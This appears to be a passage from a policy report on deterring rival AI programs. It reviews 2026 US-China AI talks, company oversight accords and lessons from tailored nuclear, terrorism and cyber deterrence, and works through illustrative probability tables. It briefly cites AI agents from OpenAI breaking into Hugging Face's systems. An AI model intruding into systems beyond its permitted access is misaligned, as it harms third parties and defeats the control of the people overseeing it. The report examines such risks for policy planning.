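The punishment needed to hold the leader to the agreement falls as d rises:

| Cheating that inspectors catch in time | Chance that the rival cheats and wins | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Over 167 |
| 40% | 30% | Over 100 |
| 80% | 10% | Over 33 |
| 95% | 2.5% | Over 8 |

Inspectors who miss one violation in five still reduce the necessary punishment by four fifths. The benefit may be larger in practice, because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. But if inspectors discover a violation only after the rival has built a superintelligence, it may be too late to do anything about it.

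### What Washington and Beijing offered in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government "in November".

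In a speech that month, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and were still setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round had taken place.

The two governments have committed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit their programs, so a leader who fears being overtaken gains little. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. Beijing would be more likely to believe this if Washington had a record of honest warnings about smaller incidents.

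According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should always be involved in major military operations that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Either side would be unwise to rely on an unwritten understanding with no agreed definition of a major operation.

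The understanding has a precedent that survived a change of president. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version extends this idea to other major operations. But both agreements concern how armed forces use AI, and each side could comply with both while racing to build superintelligence. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

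Xi's own statements may be more useful to a planner. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) paraphrases him as calling for the two countries to work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". An American negotiator could ask him to apply that principle to AI research, where it would mean keeping people in charge of designing new systems. Xi could agree without appearing to give in to a foreign demand.

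Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" after the summit and said both leaders wanted moderate regulation. He ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". His position leaves room for an incident channel and shared testing methods, but perhaps not for a limit that would noticeably slow American companies.

### What the companies offered

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of a slowdown, but Trump answered that the United States could not let China take the lead, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

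None of this requires anyone to slow down. Beijing could also suspect a trick, since a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would preserve the American lead. For an agreement between governments, the evaluators may be the most useful part of the proposal, because they could see whether people still make the important decisions about research. China could rely on their findings only if it had a way to check them, such as placing its own experts among the evaluators.

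At the end of September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on internal controls. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (September 2026). The companies met administration officials again on December 3. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes a White House statement that sets out what they agreed to do:

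- hire an external auditor by the end of December
- publish a plan by December 31 for technical controls that would stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways
- have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027

These measures could make accidents less likely, including accidents that harm China. But a company could keep all three promises while automating its research as fast as it liked, so Beijing can't treat the accord as a limit on the American program. Still, Trump persuaded six competing companies to accept common commitments. He would need to do this again, with legally binding commitments, before he could credibly promise restraint on their behalf.

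### The case against offering anything

Skeptics in either capital could object that assurances reward threats. If China received better chips because it had threatened to race, it would have a reason to threaten again, and other countries might copy it. This objection is strongest against sharing benefits, which can leave the rival better off than before it made the threat, and weaker against a mutual limit, which restricts both sides and gives the rival no such benefit. A government could also deliver any benefits in installments, each after inspectors confirm that the rival is complying.

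A second objection is that assurances give a rival time to cheat. Suppose both sides have twelve months of work left and agree to stop for a year, but one secretly continues at a quarter of its normal speed. It comes out three months ahead. If it can hide only enough computing power to work at 5 percent of normal speed, it gains less than three weeks. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every chip, as long as any secret project stays small. This reasoning could fail if the secret team discovered a much better algorithm. Shorter agreements, renewable after each inspection, would limit the damage.

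The reply to both objections is that a threat without an assurance gives the target no reason to comply, as with the leader in the earlier example who would have to hold back alone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this, since they expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations. But they put threats first, because they doubt that governments would be quick to accept inspections unless they risked sabotage.

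MIRI is less confident that threats would produce useful inspections. States have reason to resist blackmail, and a government that opened its laboratories under threat would have a strong incentive to hide what mattered most. The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. The September dialogue grew out of trade talks and a state visit, and neither government had publicly threatened to sabotage the other's laboratories, but the dialogue has produced no inspections.

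An American planner could test whether Beijing would accept more by starting with a small offer. Washington would legally require human approval at each stage of AI research in its own laboratories if China did the same. Each side would also let the other's experts examine the records of one laboratory. Neither would have to give up its commercial AI or admit to being second. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

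## What to do when the picture of the leader may be wrong

An American planner who made Beijing such an offer would rely on a profile in which eight of the ten entries deserve only moderate or low confidence. The Pentagon has worked from uncertain profiles before, applying tailored deterrence since 2006 to North Korea, terrorist networks and cyberattackers, but none of these efforts has produced clear proof that tailoring works.

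### North Korea

The United States and South Korea have had a Tailored Deterrence Strategy since 2013, when they signed it after North Korea's third nuclear test. They had agreed on its principles a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Press Conference with Secretary Panetta and Defense Minister Kim*. In the department's *Joint Press Conference with Secretary Hagel and Minister Kim Kwan-jin*, South Korea's defense minister said the two countries had "optimized" the strategy for the situation on the peninsula.

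Neither government has published the strategy, but official statements describe how it is tailored. It addresses one adversary's possible use of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The 2023 revision covers armistice, crisis and war, and combines American nuclear forces with South Korean conventional ones, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *55th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2023). At the meeting that approved it, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin repeated that a North Korean nuclear attack would result in the end of Kim Jong Un's regime. Kim presumably values his regime above all else. Because Austin tied the threat to nuclear use, Kim would still have something to lose if a conventional war broke out.

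North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon. But it carried out three more nuclear tests after 2013, developed missiles that can reach the United States, and in September 2023 added its nuclear policy to its constitution. South Korea's defense ministry said the allies had to revise the strategy because it did not adequately address these advances, TRT World (2023) reported. The Atlantic Council called progress toward the update limited and slow.

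*Joint Communiqué The 45th ROK-U.S. Security Consultative Meeting* (South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, 2013) credits the alliance with having "successfully deterred North Korean aggression and provocation". But in 2010, a torpedo that investigators traced to North Korea sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. North Korea has not invaded since the 1953 armistice, but 60 years had already passed without an invasion when the allies signed the tailored deterrence strategy, so the lack of one since then is little evidence of what tailoring added.

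Sean Larkin, an Air Force colonel who led an intelligence unit, thought efforts to deter North Korea had a mixed record because the stakes were unequal. In *The Limits of Tailored Deterrence* (2011), he wrote that the allies had apparently deterred a second invasion but could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, because it wanted them far more than the United States wanted to prevent them. This is discouraging for AI, since a red line on automated research also forbids building something rather than using it.

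### Terrorist networks

In May 2006, President George W. Bush said that terrorists "cannot be deterred", three months after the Pentagon had listed them among the adversaries to deter. Analysts who thought deterrence was possible looked at the parts of a network separately. A suicide bomber may welcome death, but a financier usually wants to keep his money and his freedom, and a state sponsor has territory to lose. Even the bomber wants his death to achieve something, so a defense that makes an attack look futile might discourage him. Heavy retaliation could encourage him, because it might bring the network new recruits.

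No terrorist network has repeated an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 in the United States, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to deterrence. The US government also killed and captured members of these networks, froze their money and guarded likely targets. Police who arrest a bomber on his way to an attack stop him without changing his mind. The arrest deters others only if they hear of it and give up, and people who give up seldom leave a record. Sabotage against an AI laboratory can likewise delay a project without deterring anyone.

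The Pentagon's aims were also too vague to judge. Johnson and Kelly (2014) complained in *Tailored Deterrence* that the Pentagon still did not define precisely whom or what it wanted to deter, or what it was prepared to give up to do so.

### Cyberattack

Efforts to deter cyberattacks are the closest precedent for extending deterrence to AI. In both fields, the important work happens in software that outsiders can't see, private companies own much of the equipment, and the same technology has civilian and military uses.

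The 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review already mentioned terrorist attacks in the "information" domain. The Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy discussed Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and combined threats of retaliation with better defenses and faster recovery. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile hackers at their source before they reach American networks. By 2023 it had concluded that cyber weapons held in reserve deter little by themselves. This shift from threatening attackers toward obstructing them suggests that the threats had worked less well than the Pentagon hoped.

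Estonia's experience shows why threats are hard to apply in this field. In April and May 2007, almost a million computers flooded the country's networks with traffic. According to *Estonia: Cyber Window into the Future of NATO* (Laasme, 2011), unknown people in Russia had hijacked most of the machines from the United States. The Russian government denied involvement, and a group of Russian hackers claimed responsibility. Estonia could not invoke NATO's promise of collective defense because the allies had not agreed on who the enemy was and did not know whether a cyberattack counted as an armed attack. Three foreign network experts who happened to be in the country helped limit the damage by asking operators around the world to block the hostile traffic.

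NATO adopted a cyber defense policy in 2008 and accredited a research center in Tallinn. Laasme noted that Estonia had suffered no major attack in the following three years and concluded that the strategy seemed to have worked. A little arithmetic shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that an effective policy gives a 95 percent chance of a quiet year and an ineffective one gives 80 percent, because attackers are usually busy elsewhere. Someone who began with even odds that the policy was effective would, after three quiet years, put the probability at only 63 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

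A government trying to deter a rival AI program would face the same doubts about who was responsible and whether the act crossed the threshold. Unlike Estonia, it might not notice the act at all.

### Ford's three problems

In *Conceptual Challenges of “Tailoring” Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, supports tailoring but doubts that a government can do it precisely. He gives three reasons, which he calls fidelity, temporality and plurality.

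Ford calls a complete picture of the adversary a fantasy, because it would have to include the personality, habits and assumptions of everyone who influences a nuclear decision. Some of the planner's beliefs will always be wrong, and he can't know which. Ford therefore wants him to "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough, by choosing a plan that works acceptably against several versions of the adversary. A 1974 RAND study similarly tested Soviet susceptibility to American deterrence under four sets of assumptions about how Moscow made decisions. Ford could not tell whether officials ever used such work.

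Temporality is the problem that what deters a leader can change much faster than a nuclear arsenal can. Deterring a new leader may require a different threat, and so may deterring the same leader a few years later or with different advisers. The United States plans to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, each year, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 during the Cold War, and the program is behind schedule. Ford observes that Washington adapted its forces to the mild conditions of the 1990s and now can't easily change them.

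Plurality refers to the number of adversaries. A government can send each rival a different message, but it has only one arsenal, which Ford compares to a single suit that several people have to wear. The rivals also react to one another's adjustments, and the results are hard to foresee.

Ford's answer is to tailor messages and plans while keeping a larger and more varied arsenal than any single adversary requires. Critics of Payne's case for a bigger arsenal would also object to Ford's. Ford adds that the United States may never have fully tried tailoring, which would mean finding out what an adversary most fears losing, changing its forces to threaten that, and telling the adversary so. He knows of no case in which Washington did all three, though the Carter administration's policy toward Soviet leaders and the threat to Kim's regime come close.

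### Larkin's limits and Payne's reply

Larkin had made a harsher criticism fifteen years earlier, arguing that the doctrine rests on two false assumptions: that the United States can reliably assess an adversary's decision calculus, and that it can decisively influence the adversary's choice.

Against the first, he lists errors that analysts make even with good information. They tend to see a central plan behind accidents and coincidences. They may also overlook how quickly a leader can talk himself into something. In May 1967 Egypt's leaders judged that a war with Israel would bring heavy losses and few benefits, then reversed that judgment within weeks, probably under pressure from the public at home and from other Arabs.

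Larkin's argument against the second is that people protect their beliefs from unwelcome news. A leader can fail to notice that a warning contradicts what he thinks, or he can doubt the warning, distrust its source or put it aside. Small, gradual signals are the easiest to dismiss. During the Vietnam War, Washington carefully adjusted its airstrikes and troop movements to send messages, and Hanoi missed the subtleties. Larkin would use deterrence only when both the threat and the act it is meant to prevent are unmistakable.

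This is a serious problem for MAIM because its ladder of sabotage begins with small steps that a victim might mistake for technical faults. An overwhelming threat would be easier to notice, but Larkin thinks such threats are least useful against ambiguous acts, and full automation of AI research is one.

Payne replies that tailoring can realistically aim to reduce mistakes, and that its critics are comparing it with a certainty no form of deterrence can offer. He points out that governments plan for war without knowing exactly how many warheads Russia or China has, and argues that they can plan deterrence with incomplete knowledge too. Studying an opponent may also show that a government should not rely on deterrence, which he considers a benefit.

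Payne's standard is sensible but hard to apply, since nobody can count the mistakes planners would have made without tailoring. Larkin's remedies are closer to Payne's approach than his criticism suggests. He recommends profiling leaders, building several models of how an adversary decides, and having a team argue the adversary's side. They disagree mainly about how confident planners should be in the result.

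### How AI changes these problems

Incomplete knowledge of a leader's views is a bigger problem with AI than with nuclear weapons. Every leader knows roughly what a nuclear weapon does, but superintelligence does not exist yet. A planner has to estimate what Xi believes about it, and Xi may not have made up his mind, in which case even perfect spying could not reveal his view.

AI also changes much faster. The American and South Korean governments needed about a year to turn agreed principles into a signed strategy. If Washington had begun similar work on rival AI programs in February 2026, it would finish around February 2027. By August 2026, Anthropic's index of AI-led research had already risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Waiting ten years to revise the strategy, as happened in Korea, would be far too long.

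Planners can adjust some tools quickly when their picture of the leader changes. Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips with one announcement in November 2026, and a president can change a message in an afternoon. Other tools probably take years to build, such as hidden access to a foreign laboratory's computers or a corps of inspectors both sides trust. Planners should start on these early and expect to revise the threats and offers that depend on them.

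The strategy itself can change a leader's preferences. Wright (2025) warns that going to war reliably changes what people want in ways they fail to anticipate, and asks planners to imagine how each side will think on day 30, day 100 and day 1,000. A leader who would have accepted a limit on AI research before any sabotage may refuse it once engineers have died.

American planners may also have to stop assuming that the United States is stronger than its opponent. *Getting a Grip on Tailored Deterrence* (2012) argues that the doctrine tacitly relies on this assumption. In AI, the American advantage could shrink within a single planning cycle, and a Chinese planner who wants to deter Washington does not have such an advantage now.

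Ford's remedy of keeping excess capacity transfers badly to AI. A rival would see a large stock of cyber weapons aimed at its laboratories as preparation for an attack, and spare computing power as preparation for a race. Extra analysts, backup systems and inspectors would alarm the rival less and would be useful whatever its leader turned out to want.

### Other audiences

A government can tailor its capabilities to different AI rivals more easily than it could with the single arsenal Ford describes, since Washington can set separate export rules for each country and the tools for entering one laboratory may not work on another. It is harder to tailor public statements, which every rival can hear. Libya gave up its nuclear program after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and some analysts think fear of a similar fate helped persuade it. Others think North Korea and Iran drew the opposite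 lesson and wanted nuclear weapons more.

Suppose Washington publicly threatened to sabotage any Chinese laboratory that fully automated its AI research. The table gives some plausible reactions.

| Audience | What it might conclude | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Washington wants to keep its lead | Protect its laboratories, or demand an equal limit |
| Chinese companies | They are now military targets | Hide their progress and spread out their work |
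| Russian government | Its own program could be next | Spy more, and cooperate with Beijing |
| American allies | Chinese retaliation could hit their chip plants or networks, and the limit might one day apply to them | Ask for exemptions, or press for talks |
| American companies | Their main competitor is in trouble, or Washington will soon restrict them too | Race toward the line, or lobby against it |

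American AI companies could undermine the threat. If they sped up because they expected Washington to hold China back, Beijing would see a race and have less reason to comply.

A private warning avoids some of this, but it may leak, and a government can't secretly impose a limit on its own companies. The safest combination is probably a public rule that applies to every country, including the one announcing it, and private messages about the consequences. The planner would tailor only the private promises and threats.

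### Choosing a strategy without knowing the leader

A planner who can't tell what kind of leader he faces can compare how well each strategy would work against several kinds. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader is mainly fearful, a 30 percent chance that he mainly wants growth, and a 20 percent chance that he wants dominance. The planner's three strategies are punishment, denial, and an arrangement in which both sides accept limits that inspectors can check and keep the means of sabotage in reserve. The table gives invented chances that the leader would hold back under each strategy.

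| Strategy | Fearful | Growth-seeking | Dominance-seeking | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| Denial | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| Mutual limits, denial in reserve | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

The planner can drop punishment if mutual limits are available, because it never does better than they do. The choice between the other two depends on his rule for choosing:

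- **Best average.** Mutual limits win easily, with 0.67 against 0.43.
- **Best worst case.** Denial wins, because its chance never falls below 0.4. This rule ignores the planner's estimate that a dominance-seeker is unlikely.
- **Least regret.** The planner asks how far each strategy could fall short of the best one for the leader he turns out to face. Mutual limits fall short by at most 0.1, denial by 0.4 and punishment by 0.5, so he picks mutual limits.
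- **Good enough, as Ford recommends.** The answer depends on the standard. If the planner insists on at least 0.3 against every leader, both denial and mutual limits qualify. At 0.4 only denial does, and at 0.5 nothing does.

At the 0.5 standard, the planner would reach Payne's conclusion that he should not rely on deterrence. He would then put more effort into defending his own country's systems and preparing for a rival's success.

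The best-average rule is the most reasonable one here unless the planner badly distrusts his estimates. If the odds between the fearful and growth-seeking leaders stay at five to three, denial has the better average only when the chance of a dominance-seeker exceeds about 76 percent. Failure against a dominance-seeker could be far more dangerous than failure against the others, but with the original odds it would have to be more than 13 times as bad before denial became the better choice.

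The larger difficulty is that mutual limits may be unavailable while President Trump opposes binding rules for American companies. The planner then has to choose between denial and punishment, whose averages are close. Punishment becomes the better choice if the planner raises the probability that the leader is a growth-seeker above about 44 percent and keeps the probabilities of the other two types in the same proportion to each other. An analyst who believed the public evidence about Xi might well raise it that high.

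In the same example, a government gains much more from being able to offer mutual limits than from knowing its opponent perfectly. If the planner always knew which leader he faced and chose the best strategy for that leader, the average chance of restraint would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 with mutual limits available, and from 0.43 to 0.49 without them.

### When to revise the strategy

Larkin warns that people overestimate their influence on others, so a government will be tempted to credit its own threats whenever a rival holds back. A planner can guard against this by writing down in advance what he expects to see if the strategy is working and what he expects if it is failing. Some signs would be worth more than a quiet year:

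| Sign | What it might mean | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| The leader makes his laboratories keep people in charge, at some cost to their progress | He is holding back, perhaps for reasons of his own | Keep the threat as it is and deliver any promised benefit |
| His officials ask exactly where the line is | He takes it seriously, or wants to get as close as he can | Make the line clearer |
| Advanced chips disappear into protected or secret sites | He fears sabotage, or is preparing to cross the line | Look for more evidence before adding threats |
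| He refuses an equal limit that both sides could check | He may want dominance, or may think the inspectors are spies | Change the inspection terms and offer again |
| A new leader or chief adviser takes over | The profile is out of date | Start the assessment again |
| A laboratory reports AI research with no human involvement | The red line may already be too late | Redefine the act to be deterred |

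A refusal is informative, but one is seldom enough to justify a new strategy. Suppose, as in the earlier example about ambition and fear, that 80 percent of dominance-seekers would refuse an equal limit and 20 percent of other leaders would. One refusal would raise the chance that this leader wants dominance from 20 percent to 50 percent. Mutual limits would still have the better average outcome, so the planner should propose them again. A second, independent refusal would raise the chance to 80 percent, high enough to make denial the better choice. But both refusals might have the same innocent cause, such as a fear that inspectors would pick targets for sabotage, and then the second would add much less evidence than the first. The planner should therefore change the terms of inspection before asking again.
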